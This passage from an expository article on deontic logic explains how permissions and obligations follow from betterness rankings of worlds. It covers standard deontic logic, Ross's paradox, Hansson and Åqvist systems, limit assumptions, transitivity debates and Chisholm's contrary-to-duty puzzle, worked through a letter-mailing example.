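# Deontic logics based on betterness: deriving permissions from a ranking, and their use in rules for machine agents

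## Obligation, permission and the ideal worlds of standard deontic logic

Deontic logic, named after a Greek word for what is binding or proper, is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies what follows from a set of duties and permissions, and when such a set contradicts itself. For instance, if you must return a friend's car by noon, then you may return it by noon and you may not keep it until evening. Such a theory is clearly useful to philosophers and lawyers. Computer scientists took it up too, because they also write norms that people or machines can break. In *Introduction*, an overview of the field, McNamara and Prakken give the example of a library database with the constraint that borrowers ought to return books within three weeks. The database must be able to record violations of this constraint.

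The best-known system, standard deontic logic (SDL), divides possible situations into those in which everything is as it should be and the rest. Many later systems instead rank situations or actions from better to worse, and derive from the ranking what is obligatory and what is permitted. These systems use SDL's vocabulary and were developed largely in response to its problems.

### Defining permission from obligation

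OA means "A is obligatory" and PA means "A is permitted". Logicians usually take one of these as basic and define the other notions from it. If obligation is basic, A is permitted when not-A is not obligatory, and forbidden when not-A is obligatory. For example, you may smoke here unless you have a duty not to, in which case smoking is forbidden.

These definitions copy the relation between necessity and possibility, since "possible" means "not necessary that not". Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, trace the analogy to fourteenth-century philosophers who treated the logic of duty as a branch of the logic of necessity, and to Leibniz, who described the permitted as what a good person can possibly do and the obligatory as what a good person necessarily does. The analogy fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people neglect their duties and do forbidden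 things.

This definition of "permitted" is weak enough to include obligatory acts. As the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (1968) remarks in *Directives and Norms*, I am permitted to do my duty. Ross uses the separate term "liberty" for acts that are neither commanded nor prohibited, such as wearing a red tie; most logicians call them "optional". The definition also treats permission as only the absence of a prohibition, so an act that no legislator ever thought about counts as permitted. Whether explicitly granting permission adds anything to this is a separate question.

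### Standard deontic logic

A possible world is a way things could be, specified fully enough to make every sentence of the language either true or false. A sentence is necessary if it is true in all possible worlds and possible if it is true in at least one. Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, points out that the worlds can equally represent the combinations of actions open to one person, rather than whole universes.

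The modern subject began in 1951 with a paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In the reprint, *Deontic Logic* (1957), the basic notion is permission, which applies to types of act such as theft or smoking. The system rests mainly on two principles. The first is that doing A or B is permitted exactly when A is permitted or B is permitted. The second is that, for any act, either the act or its negation is permitted, since otherwise a person could not act at all without doing something forbidden. With these principles von Wright could test a deontic formula by a truth table, much as in ordinary propositional logic. Although it is trivially true that one either smokes or does not smoke, he saw no logical reason to call that disjunction obligatory.

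Later logicians attached the operators to whole sentences and dropped the refusal. The result is SDL, which adds a definition, two axioms and a rule to the laws of propositional logic. In these, "A → B" is the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false.

- Definition of P: PA holds exactly when O(not-A) does not.
- Axiom K: if O(A → B) and OA, then OB.
- Axiom D: if OA, then PA.
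- Rule RN: if A is a theorem, so is OA.

Axiom D excludes conflicts of duty because, by the definition of P, it means that A and not-A are never both obligatory. Rule RN adds what von Wright left out, and it oddly implies that something is always obligatory, even in a universe without agents. Few people defend it on its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes it as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied class of modal logics.

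The semantics is simpler than the axioms. Each world has a non-empty set of ideal worlds, in which all the norms of the original world are met. The four statuses depend on whether A is true in all, only some, or none of these ideal worlds.

| Status of A | In terms of O | Where A is true |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | OA | in every ideal world |
| Permitted | not O(not-A) | in at least one ideal world |
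| Forbidden | O(not-A) | in no ideal world |
| Optional | neither OA nor O(not-A) | in some ideal worlds but not all |

Axiom K holds in this picture because if A → B and A are true in every ideal world, so is B. Axiom D holds because there is at least one ideal world, so if A is true in all of them, it is true in at least one. If there were no ideal worlds, everything would be obligatory and nothing permitted. The formulas true in every model of this kind are exactly the theorems of SDL.

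Few specialists now treat SDL as the standard its name suggests. For that reason, Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, uses the term "monadic deontic logic" instead. SDL is still widely used as a benchmark.

### Closure under consequence

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory. This law, called closure under consequence, follows from the division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. If B follows logically from A, then B is true in every world where A is true. If A is obligatory, it is true in all the ideal worlds, so B is true in all of them too and is therefore obligatory. There is also a short axiomatic proof. If A → B is a theorem, RN gives O(A → B), and K then lets us derive OB from OA.

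A parallel law holds for permission. If A is true in at least one ideal world and B follows from A, then B is also true in that world, so PA implies PB.

Sven Ove Hansson calls the closure law for obligation "necessitation" (a name modal logicians more often use for the rule RN) and blames it for most of the paradoxes of deontic logic. One of his examples is a duty to take a boat without its owner's consent and use it to rescue someone who is drowning. This composite act logically entails taking the boat without consent, so by closure there is an obligation to do that too, although nobody has such a duty in isolation.

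Medieval authors had already found cases like this one. Hilpinen and McNamara report an example from Stephen Langton, who died in 1228. A son may have a duty to visit his ailing father. He can do that only if his father is ailing, yet nobody would conclude that the father has to be ill for everything to be as it should. Langton wrote about willing, but his point applies directly to "ought" as well. In the fourteenth century, Roger Roseth gave a similar example for permission. I may repent of my sin, and repenting of it entails being in sin, yet I am not permitted to be in sin.

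However, Danielsson (2008) observes in *Alf Ross igen* that if one removes the law from von Wright's 1951 logic, not much is left.

### Ross's paradox

The most famous case against closure is also the plainest. In 1941 Alf Ross found it obvious that one cannot derive the command "Post the letter or burn it!" from the command "Post the letter!". Deontic logicians restate the example with "ought":

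*You ought to mail the letter. So you ought to mail it or burn it.*

The same step with "may" sounds no better:

*You may mail the letter. So you may mail it or burn it.*

SDL proves both in one step each. Let M be "you mail the letter" and B be "you burn the letter". A disjunction follows from either of its parts, so M implies "M or B". OM therefore implies O(M or B) by closure for obligation, and PM implies P(M or B) by closure for permission. Von Wright's 1951 laws are already enough for both inferences.

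The derived obligation to mail the letter or burn it is odd because someone who burns the letter fulfils it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the offender claims in defence to have done at least one thing right. But SDL does not imply that burning the letter is permitted. If you mail the letter and burn nothing in every ideal world, then B is true in none of them, so burning is forbidden, while "M or B" is true in all of them, so it is obligatory. Anyone who burns the letter has still broken the duty to mail it.

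The word "may" raises a further difficulty. A person told "you may mail it or burn it" normally understands that they can choose either, which logicians call free choice permission. In a footnote, von Wright restricts "permitted to do A or B" to the sense "permitted to do at least one of the two". On that reading, the inference from "you may mail it" to "you may mail it or burn it" is harmless, but someone who gives permission in those words probably means more than that.

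### What two classes cannot express

Burning the letter and mailing it a day late are both violations, but most people would say burning it is worse. SDL cannot express this difference because it only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal, without ranking the non-ideal ones.

This matters when someone asks what to do after a norm has been broken. Lewis, in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (2000), opens a paper first published in 1974 with an example. Nobody ought to rob you, so it ought not to happen that someone robs you and others then help you. But given that someone has robbed you, others ought to help. In SDL, this last duty might be written as an obligatory conditional, "if someone robs you, others help you". No robbery takes place in any ideal world, so the conditional is true in all of them just because its first half is false, and that makes it obligatory. But "if someone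 robs you, others walk past" is obligatory for the same reason, as is any conditional that begins with a forbidden act. SDL therefore does not distinguish the helpful response from the callous one. Roderick Chisholm built the best-known puzzle in the field around duties of this kind in 1963.

Lewis concludes that "a mere division of worlds into the ideal and the less-than-ideal" is not enough. The example requires comparing the less-than-ideal worlds in which the robbery happens, because help follows in the best of them.

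A betterness ordering supplies the comparison. It is a relation, "at least as good as", between worlds (or, in some systems, between actions). One world is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the other is not at least as good in return. Two worlds are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. Suppose that your instructions are to mail a letter today and to leave it sealed, and consider four worlds:

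- w1: you mail the letter today, sealed.
- w2: you mail it a week late, sealed.
- w3: you mail it today, after opening and reading it.
- w4: you burn it.

Let w1 be strictly better than the other three, and let w2 and w3 each be strictly better than w4. Logicians' terms for such orderings, as Parent defines them, apply as follows.

The ordering is *reflexive* if every world is at least as good as itself, which hardly anyone disputes. It is *transitive* if, whenever one world is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Here w1 is at least as good as w2 and w2 is at least as good as w4, so transitivity requires w1 to be at least as good as w4, and it is. Some moral philosophers and economists reject transitivity, and a committee that ranks outcomes by majority vote can violate it by preferring a first outcome to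 a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

The ordering is *total* if, of any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other. In the example, this depends on how the rule-maker ranks w2 and w3, which is still unsettled. If the rule-maker regards a late letter as worse than an opened one, or the reverse, or regards them as equally bad, the ordering is total. If the rule-maker has no view on how to weigh punctuality against privacy, then neither world is at least as good as the other, the two are *incomparable*, and the ordering is not total.

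Being incomparable is different from being equally good, as a small improvement shows. A world where you mail the sealed letter six days late instead of seven is slightly better than w2. If w2 and w3 were equally good, transitivity would make this new world strictly better than w3. If they are incomparable, that doesn't follow, and the new world may also be incomparable with w3.

These properties affect which deontic laws hold. In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, Goble (2003) uses a rule that does not presuppose ideal worlds. OA is true if A is true in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. Goble proves that when the orderings are reflexive, transitive and total, the theorems are exactly those of SDL. Without totality, axiom D fails, because incomparable worlds can produce conflicting obligations. Suppose that w2 and w3 are the only worlds under comparison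 and that they are incomparable. The letter stays sealed in w2, and no other world is at least as good as w2, so it is obligatory to leave the letter sealed. The letter is opened in w3, so by the same reasoning it is also obligatory to open it.

Goble also shows that orderings with only two levels yield the same theorems as total orderings with any number of levels. So a ranking adds no new laws when the language has only unconditional obligations and permissions. The lower levels matter when the language includes the conditional statements O(B/A), "B is obligatory given A", and P(B/A), "B is permitted given A".

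### Ranking worlds or ranking actions

Two quite different methods derive permissions from a betterness ordering, one associated with Bengt Hansson and the other with Sven Ove Hansson.

In 1969, Bengt Hansson defined obligation using a ranking of worlds. Something is obligatory given A if it is true in all the best worlds where A is true. With no condition, the best worlds overall serve as SDL's ideal worlds. In the letter example, the best world is w1, so mailing the letter today is obligatory. If the day has passed, w1 and w3 are no longer available. The best remaining world is w2, so the duty is to mail the letter late rather than burn it.

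From 1990 on, Sven Ove Hansson ranked the actions themselves instead of selecting the best worlds. Under his approach, any action better than a permitted one is also permitted. For example, if you may mail a letter late, and mailing it on time is better, then you may mail it on time.

The choice between ranking worlds and ranking actions bears directly on Ross's paradox. The derivation of closure assumed only that the obligatory is whatever is true in all the ideal worlds, however those worlds are selected. A system that selects the best worlds from a ranking and counts whatever is true in all of them as obligatory therefore keeps closure for any fixed condition A, and with it both of Ross's inferences. If one ranks actions instead, the derivation has no selected set of worlds to start from, and whether closure holds depends on how the ranking places an action relative to its logical consequences.

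## Permission as truth in some best world

Between 1968 and 1973, Sven Danielsson, Bengt Hansson and David Lewis each published a semantics in which a ranking of worlds determines what is obligatory under a given condition. Hansson's version is the simplest, and most later work starts from it. Danielsson and Lewis used a different rule, which agrees with Hansson's for well-behaved rankings but can differ when worlds are incomparable or when no world is best.

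A model in Hansson's style has three parts: a non-empty set of worlds, a betterness ordering on them, and an assignment that fixes which basic sentences are true in which worlds. Call a world in which A is true an A-world. Then:

- O(B/A) holds if all the best A-worlds are B-worlds.
- P(B/A) holds if at least one of the best A-worlds is a B-world.

As in SDL, permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so P(B/A) means "not O(not-B/A)". The unconditional OB and PB are the special case in which A is a tautology, so the best worlds are chosen from all worlds. In the version that Parent surveys, the whole model has one ranking, so the same conditional obligations hold in every world. Someone who has burned the letter has the same conditional obligations as someone who has mailed it, and they differ only in which conditions they meet.

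### A computation with four worlds

The letter example has four worlds: w1 (mailed today, sealed), w2 (mailed a week late, sealed), w3 (mailed today, opened) and w4 (burned unopened). If the rule-maker now decides that opening a letter is worse than mailing it late, the ranking from best to worst is w1, w2, w3, w4.

To find out what is obligatory given A, list the A-worlds, keep the best of them, and see what is true there.

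| Condition | Worlds that meet it | Best of these | Obligatory under the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w1 | mail it today, leave it sealed |
| you do not mail it today | w2, w4 | w2 | mail it late, leave it sealed |
| you open it | w3 | w3 | mail it today |
| you break at least one instruction | w2, w3, w4 | w2 | mail it late, leave it sealed |

The last row makes lateness a duty only in the sense that, if you are going to break an instruction, you should break the one about punctuality.

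Suppose instead that the rule-maker regards w2 and w3 as equally good. The last row then has two best worlds. You mail the letter in both, so mailing it is still obligatory. But you may open it, because you open it in w3, and you may leave it sealed, because you leave it sealed in w2. An act is permitted but not obligatory only when you do it in some best worlds and not in others. In this semantics, then, you have a choice only when worlds tie for best or, as shown below, when the ranking does not compare them.

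The table also shows that the familiar inference from O(B/A) to O(B/A and C), called strengthening the antecedent, can fail. Mailing the letter today is obligatory without any condition, but it is not obligatory given that you do not mail it today. The inference must fail in such cases if Hansson's semantics is to yield sensible advice for people who have already broken a rule.

### Maximal and optimal worlds

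"Best" can mean *maximal* or *optimal*. A world is maximal among the A-worlds if no A-world is strictly better than it, and optimal among them if it is at least as good as every A-world. Every optimal world is maximal, but the converse can fail.

Suppose the rule-maker has no view on how w2 compares with w3, and you are going to break at least one instruction. No world where you do so is strictly better than w2 or w3, so both are maximal. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. If "best" means maximal, the results are the same as for a tie: you must mail the letter, and you may open it or not. If "best" means optimal, there are no best worlds. "All the best worlds are B-worlds" is then true for every B, because there are no exceptions, and "at least one best world is a B-world" is false for every B, so everything is obligatory, including burning the letter, and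 nothing is permitted.

The two readings coincide when the ordering is total. Suppose an A-world x is maximal, and compare it with any other A-world y. By totality, x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x. In the second case, x must still be at least as good as y, since otherwise y would be strictly better. So x is optimal.

Parent found both readings in the literature, often with no sign that the author had noticed the difference. Hansson, David Makinson and John Horty use maximality, while Wolfgang Spohn and Lennart Åqvist use optimality. Some authors do not say which they mean, and a few swap the two words. Maximality is safer for a rule-maker who has left some comparisons open, because if the top candidates have not been compared, both remain permitted. Under optimality, the same gap can leave nothing permitted.

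### The limit assumption

Even a total ordering can lack best worlds if there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose you must mail a letter by noon, and if you miss noon, the sooner the better. There is no first moment after noon, so for any world in which you mail the letter late, there is a better one in which you mail it a little sooner. None of these late worlds is best on either reading, so given that you mail the letter after noon, everything is obligatory, including opening it.

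To exclude such cases, many logicians adopt what Lewis called the limit assumption, although Lewis himself rejected it. It has a weaker and a stronger form:

- *Limitedness*: if there are any A-worlds, at least one of them is best.
- *Smoothness*: every A-world is either a best A-world or strictly worse than some best A-world.

Each form has one version for maximal worlds and one for optimal worlds. Parent shows that all four versions are equivalent if the ordering is transitive and total. Without those properties they can differ, and limitedness may then exclude very little. Suppose the example also includes a world in which you open the letter and mail it after noon, and that this world is incomparable with all the others. It is maximal, since no world is better, and it is the only maximal world that meets the condition. Limitedness therefore holds, but everything true in that world is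 now obligatory, including opening the letter, merely because every other world has a better one. Smoothness excludes this case because the worlds with a sealed letter are neither maximal nor worse than a maximal one.

A rule-maker usually distinguishes only finitely many situations, in which case the trouble can come only from the shape of the ordering. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, proves that finite models alone can characterize the main systems. These models replace limitedness with the requirement that strict betterness has no cycles, and smoothness with transitivity.

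### Åqvist's systems

Åqvist rebuilt three of Hansson's systems in a richer language. Unlike Hansson, he allowed formulas that mix facts with obligations, and obligations about obligations. He also added an operator for what is settled as true, meaning true in every world. He called the systems E, F and G, from weakest to strongest, and Parent later added one between F and G. Each successive system places stronger conditions on the ordering and validates another law.

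| System | Condition if "best" means maximal | Condition if "best" means optimal | Law gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | none | none | (basic laws) |
| F | limitedness | limitedness | if A is possible, O(B/A) implies P(B/A) |
| F with cautious monotony | smoothness | smoothness | O(B/A) and O(C/A) imply O(C/A and B) |
| G | smoothness, transitivity and totality | smoothness and transitivity | P(B/A) and O(C/A) imply O(C/A and B) |

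Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2022), in *Dyadic Obligations*, describe E as the weakest known logic of conditional obligation based on preference. Its laws hold for any relation between worlds, even one that makes no sense as a ranking. Besides closure under consequence for a fixed condition, they include these:

- O(A/A).
- If O(B/A) and O(C/A), then O(B and C/A).
- If O(C/A) and O(C/B), then O(C/A or B).
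- If O(C/A and B), then O(B → C/A).

The first of these is the most disputed. It implies that you ought to burn the letter, given that you burn it. This holds under every ranking, because the best A-worlds are all A-worlds. It is not what people normally mean by "ought", though it can be read as a harmless result of holding the condition fixed.

The last law holds because a world that is best in a larger group is also best in any smaller group it belongs to. If B is true in a best A-world, that world is also one of the best worlds where A and B are both true, so C is true there as well. When A is a tautology, the law reduces to O(C/B) implying O(B → C). So Hansson's conditional obligation implies the one that SDL can express. The converse fails, which is why SDL could not distinguish helping the victim of a robbery from walking past.

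In E, the conflicting duties O(B/A) and O(not-B/A) can both hold, but only if there are no best A-worlds, since B would have to be both true and false in any such world. Everything is then obligatory under A, which logicians call *deontic explosion*. F prevents this by requiring every possible condition to have a best world, so whatever is obligatory under a possible condition is also permitted.

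The next law, cautious monotony, means that meeting one obligation leaves your other obligations under the same condition in force. The proof uses smoothness. Suppose B and C are true in all the best A-worlds, and let x be a best world among those where A and B are both true. If x were not a best A-world, then by smoothness some best A-world would be strictly better than x. B is true in that world too, so x would not be best among the worlds where A and B are both true, which contradicts the choice of x. So x is a best A-world, and C is true in it.

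Surprisingly many properties have no effect on the laws by themselves. Reflexivity has none at any step of the ladder. Totality affects the laws only under the maximal reading, and only when combined with transitivity and smoothness. Under the same reading, transitivity has no effect without totality.

A construction by Parent shows why totality alone adds no laws. Parent takes any ordering, with "best" read as optimal, and replaces each world with infinitely many copies, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Copy n of world a counts as at least as good as copy m of world b if a is at least as good as b or n is at least as large as m. The new ordering is total, since of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. But a copy's number cannot make it best, because if a was not at least as good as some A-world b, then copy n of a is not at least as good as copy n + 1 of b. The new best worlds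 are therefore exactly the copies of the old best worlds, and the same formulas are true. The new ordering is usually not transitive, so the construction does not work for orderings that must be both total and transitive.

Someone can accept a law of obligation without accepting the condition on the ordering that guarantees it. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) used a theorem prover to check that each condition guarantees its law. They also found counterexamples to the converse. In one small model, cautious monotony holds although the ordering contains a loop and is not smooth.

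The stronger logics coincide with ones that philosophers and computer scientists developed for other purposes. G, for example, is one of Lewis's logics for "if it had been the case that" sentences. Rozplokhas notes that work on ordinary conditionals rarely uses the weaker logics, because without transitivity and smoothness the notion of consequence is not well behaved. But both properties are controversial for comparisons of goodness, so the weaker logics E and F deserve more attention in deontic logic than elsewhere.

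### Rational monotony

G adds the law of *rational monotony*. If B is permitted given A, and C is obligatory given A, then C is still obligatory given both A and B. Doing something permitted therefore leaves your other duties unchanged. This restricted form of strengthening the antecedent is attractive because, without it, a person who acts on a permission has to work out all their duties again.

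If the ordering is transitive and total, the law is easy to prove. Let x be a best A-world where B is true, and let y be any best world among those where A and B are both true. Then y is at least as good as x, and x is at least as good as every A-world. By transitivity, y is one of the best A-worlds, so every duty that holds given A is met in it.

Parent shows with only three worlds that the law fails when worlds are incomparable and "best" means maximal. The letter example can supply the story. Suppose today is Monday, and consider these worlds:

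- v: you mail the letter sealed, six days late, on Sunday.
- w2: you mail it sealed, seven days late, on the following Monday.
- w3: you mail it today, after opening it.

Here v is strictly better than w2, and w3 is incomparable with both. You break an instruction in all three. The maximal worlds are v and w3. In both, you mail the letter no more than six days late, so that is obligatory. In w3 you mail it on a Monday, so mailing it on a Monday is permitted. Now suppose you do mail it on a Monday. This rules out v, where you mail it on a Sunday, and no remaining world is better than w2, so the maximal worlds are now w2 and w3. In w2 the letter is seven days late, so using the permission has removed the duty to mail it no more than six days late.

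This is hard to defend as moral reasoning, since Mondays have nothing to do with how late a letter may be. Mailing on a Monday is permitted only because of w3, but w2 also satisfies the condition "on a Monday". If the rule-maker had granted the narrower permission to mail the letter today after opening it, the duty would still hold.

Comparing w3 with v would also remove the problem. If v is strictly better than w3, then w3 is not among the best worlds and mailing on a Monday was never permitted. If w3 is at least as good as v, then by transitivity w3 is strictly better than w2, so w2 is no longer among the best worlds.

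Under the optimal reading, transitivity is enough for rational monotony, so Spohn could argue that requiring totality was pointless. But rational monotony holds in this example only because no world is optimal and therefore nothing is permitted.

### Reading the ordering back from permissions

So far the ordering has determined the permissions, but we can also define the ordering from the permissions. A is at least as good as B if A is permitted given that A or B is true, and strictly better if B is also forbidden under that condition. Lewis used a definition of this kind. In the original ranking of the four worlds, if you either mail the letter late or burn it, then mailing it late is permitted and burning it is forbidden, so mailing it late is better than burning it.

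How much of the ordering can be recovered from permissions depends on the meaning of "best". Suppose that the ordering is reflexive and that each world has a sentence true only in that world. Under the optimal reading, when the choice is between w2 and w3, the sentence for w2 is permitted exactly if w2 is at least as good as w3, so pairwise permissions reproduce the ordering. Under the maximal reading, the sentence for w2 is permitted unless w3 is strictly better. If the two worlds are incomparable, the sentences for both are therefore permitted, just as they would be if the worlds were equally good. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparing both worlds with a third, such as the Sunday world for w2 and w3.

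The recovered relation compares sentences, which are usually true in many worlds, and it need not have the same properties as the ordering of worlds. The three worlds of the last example also show this. Under the maximal reading:

- Mailing the letter a week late is at least as good as mailing it on a Monday, since w2 is one of the best worlds where you do either.
- Mailing it on a Monday is at least as good as mailing it six days late, because w3 is one of the best worlds where you do either.
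- Mailing it a week late is not at least as good as mailing it six days late, because v is strictly better than w2.

So the relation between sentences is not transitive here, even though the ordering of worlds is. Parent proves that the relation between sentences is transitive if the ordering of worlds is transitive and either the ordering is also total or one uses the optimal reading.

### Doubts about transitivity

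Some doubts about transitivity come from small differences. Most people would regard two letters mailed one second apart as equally good. If equal goodness is transitive, a letter mailed a year late is then as good as one mailed today, because a long series of one-second steps connects them.

This argument counts only against the transitivity of equal goodness, so one may reply to it by weakening transitivity instead of giving it up. Parent and Benzmüller consider several weaker conditions, including these:

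- *Quasi-transitivity*: strict betterness is transitive, but equal goodness need not be.
- *Acyclicity*: no series of strictly better worlds leads back to its starting point.
- *The interval order condition*: the ordering is reflexive, and if a is at least as good as b and c is at least as good as d, then a is at least as good as d or c is at least as good as b. This suits cases where differences count only above some threshold.

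Under the maximal reading, quasi-transitivity and acyclicity add no laws of obligation. The interval order condition adds the law that if C is obligatory given "A or B", then it is obligatory given A or obligatory given B.

More serious doubts come from population ethics. In Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, everyone in population A has a very high quality of life. Population A+ consists of an equally large and equally happy group, plus some extra people whose lives are less good but still worth living. Population B has as many people as A+ and no inequality, with an average quality of life slightly above that of A+ but below that of A. Three judgments seem plausible:

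- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- B is strictly better than A+, because it has a higher average and is more equal.
- A is strictly better than B. Otherwise, repeating the same steps would lead to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than A.

These judgments form a cycle, and the philosopher Larry Temkin and others have responded by denying that "better than" is transitive. To test that response, Parent and Benzmüller used the definition of comparisons in terms of permissions to translate each judgment into conditional permissions and prohibitions, then had a computer search for models and contradictions.

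If "best" means optimal, the three judgments are inconsistent with a transitive ordering of worlds and with an interval order, but consistent with quasi-transitivity and with acyclicity. If "best" means maximal, transitivity and quasi-transitivity both lead to a contradiction in any finite model. Infinite models can avoid the contradiction, but only with an endless series of better and better worlds, which brings back the danger of explosion. Acyclicity causes no contradiction on any of the readings tried, because one of the three judgments is only "at least as good as", so the circle is not one of strict betterness. Someone who holds all three judgments can therefore keep much of the order among worlds, though not full transitivity.

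### Cycles

Acyclicity can also fail, as it does for the committee whose majority votes form a cycle. Each of its three outcomes is strictly worse than another, so none is maximal or optimal, and Hansson's rule again makes everything obligatory. Three worlds are enough for this to happen, so it is a practical concern for a rule-maker who combines several rankings by voting.

One repair, which Parent credits to a 2009 paper by Sven Ove Hansson (not Bengt), is to count one world as at least as good as another if a series of "at least as good" steps leads from the first to the second. Each outcome in the committee's cycle then counts as at least as good as every other, so all three are best and permitted. An outcome worse than these three remains excluded if no such series leads from it back to them. With finitely many worlds, there is always at least one best world under this method. The method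 changes nothing if the ordering is already transitive.

The repair has a drawback when the condition rules out part of the cycle. Suppose the third outcome is unavailable. A series of steps still leads from the second outcome through the third to the first, so the first and second both count as best and the committee may choose either. Yet one would expect the first to be obligatory, because the majority prefers it to the second. Allowing only steps through available worlds would avoid this, but would require a different ranking for each condition.

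### A rule that tolerates conflicts

Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis avoided the notion of a best world. On their rule, O(B/A) holds if there are no A-worlds, or if B is true in some A-world and in every A-world at least as good as that one.

Lewis favored this rule because it does not need the limit assumption. In the letter example, given that you mail the letter after noon, you ought to mail it by 1:00, because there is a world where you mail it at 1:00 and in every world at least as good you mail it by then. By the same reasoning, you ought to mail it by 12:30, and by 12:01. But you are not obliged to open it, so there is no explosion. The result is still slightly strange, because there is a duty for every deadline after noon, and you can meet any finite number of these duties but not all of them. If the ordering is transitive and total, the laws of this rule are exactly those of G,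 with or without the limit assumption.

When some worlds are incomparable, the rule allows duties to conflict. Goble's rule for unconditional obligations is a version of the same idea. It made it obligatory both to leave the letter sealed and to open it. Parent also describes a more complicated rule, due to John Burgess and others. It requires that for every A-world there is an A-world at least as good, above which all A-worlds are B-worlds. The table compares the four rules for someone who breaks at least one instruction, when w2 and w3 are incomparable.

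| Rule | Leaving it sealed | Opening it | Mailing it | Burning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All maximal worlds | optional | optional | obligatory | forbidden |
| All optimal worlds | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory and forbidden |
| Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory | forbidden |
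| Burgess | optional | optional | obligatory | forbidden |

For a reflexive and transitive ordering, Burgess's rule validates exactly the laws of F with cautious monotony. It prevents conflicts without requiring totality or the limit assumption, but it does not validate rational monotony.

The row for Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis describes a real dilemma. You ought to leave the letter sealed and you ought to open it, so neither is permitted, although one of them is bound to happen. The conflict does not spread to other acts, and burning the letter is still forbidden. Parent and Benzmüller confirmed by machine that a conflict makes everything obligatory under the maximal reading but not under Lewis's version of the threshold rule, for which a model with two worlds is a counterexample.

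The conflict doesn't spread to other duties because two duties no longer imply a duty to do both. In SDL, OA and OB together imply O(A and B), so two contradictory duties would produce a duty to do the impossible, and by closure a duty to do anything at all. Goble therefore concludes that a logic with conflicts must give up this step to keep closure and classical logic. Without totality, the threshold rule gives it up. One world can support the duty to leave the letter sealed and another the duty to open it, but no world supports both.

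This solution invalidates some inferences even where duties do not conflict. If you ought to do A because of one world and ought to do B because of another, incomparable one, it does not follow that you ought to do both, even if you can. In the conditional version, cautious monotony also fails, although rational monotony still holds if the ordering is transitive. Whether these losses are acceptable depends largely on whether one believes that real dilemmas exist. Those who think that a missing comparison leaves the choice open will prefer maximal worlds, or Burgess's rule.

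Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, also explains conflicts by noting that a person may be subject to several standards at once, each with its own ranking. Federal law may require one thing and the rules of a game the opposite. Goble therefore distinguishes an "indefinite" ought, which covers whatever at least one standard requires, from a "core" ought, which covers only what every standard requires. If each ranking is reflexive, transitive and total, the core ought obeys all the laws of SDL and never produces a conflict. The indefinite ought still can, because one standard may require what another forbids.

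## Duties that arise when a rule has been broken

Duties from one coherent standard can seem to conflict when some of them apply only to people who have already broken another rule, as the duty to apologize for breaking a promise does. Roderick Chisholm named these contrary-to-duty obligations. Bengt Hansson had them in mind when he introduced conditional obligation. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, quote his remark that such obligations concern what someone should do after violating a primary one.

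### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 Chisholm described a man whose neighbors need help:

1. He ought to go and help them.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer (1983) go through the possible translations into SDL and find that none preserves both features.

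Let H be "he goes to help" and T be "he tells them he is coming". Sentence 1 is OH and sentence 4 is not-H. In sentences 2 and 3, the O can cover either the whole conditional or only its second half, so there are four combinations.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(H → T) | not-H → O(not-T) | contradiction |
| H → OT | not-H → O(not-T) | 2 follows from 4 |
| O(H → T) | O(not-H → not-T) | 3 follows from 1 |
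| H → OT | O(not-H → not-T) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

The first combination is closest to the English, and it leads to a contradiction in three steps:

- OH and O(H → T) give OT, by axiom K.
- not-H and not-H → O(not-T) give O(not-T), by propositional logic.
- OT gives PT, by axiom D, and PT is the denial of O(not-T).

The other combinations are consistent, but they make the conditionals empty. H → OT is a material conditional, so it is true because the man does not go, and "if he goes, he ought to keep quiet" is true for the same reason. O(not-H → not-T) is empty in the same way as the duty to help the robbery victim, because SDL makes every conditional that begins with a forbidden act obligatory. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses these failures in class to show why conditional obligation is needed, and mentions the same pattern in European data-protection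 law.

### A ranking that makes all four sentences true

Consider four worlds:

- c1: he goes and tells them.
- c2: he goes without telling them.
- c3: he stays at home and tells them nothing.
- c4: he stays at home after telling them he is coming.

Parent ranks c1 as the best world, c4 as the worst, and the other two in between. Sentences 2 and 3 become the conditional obligations O(T/H) and O(not-T/not-H).

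| Sentence | Worlds compared | Best of these | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OH | all four | c1 | he goes |
| O(T/H) | c1, c2 | c1 | he tells them |
| O(not-T/not-H) | c3, c4 | c3 | he does not tell them |
| not-H | none | | true if the actual world is c3 or c4 |

The sentences are also independent, as small changes to the ranking show. Moving c3 to the top makes only sentence 1 false, moving c2 to the top makes only sentence 2 false, and swapping c3 and c4 makes only sentence 3 false. Sentence 4 depends only on what the man does.

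### Gentle murder and the white fence

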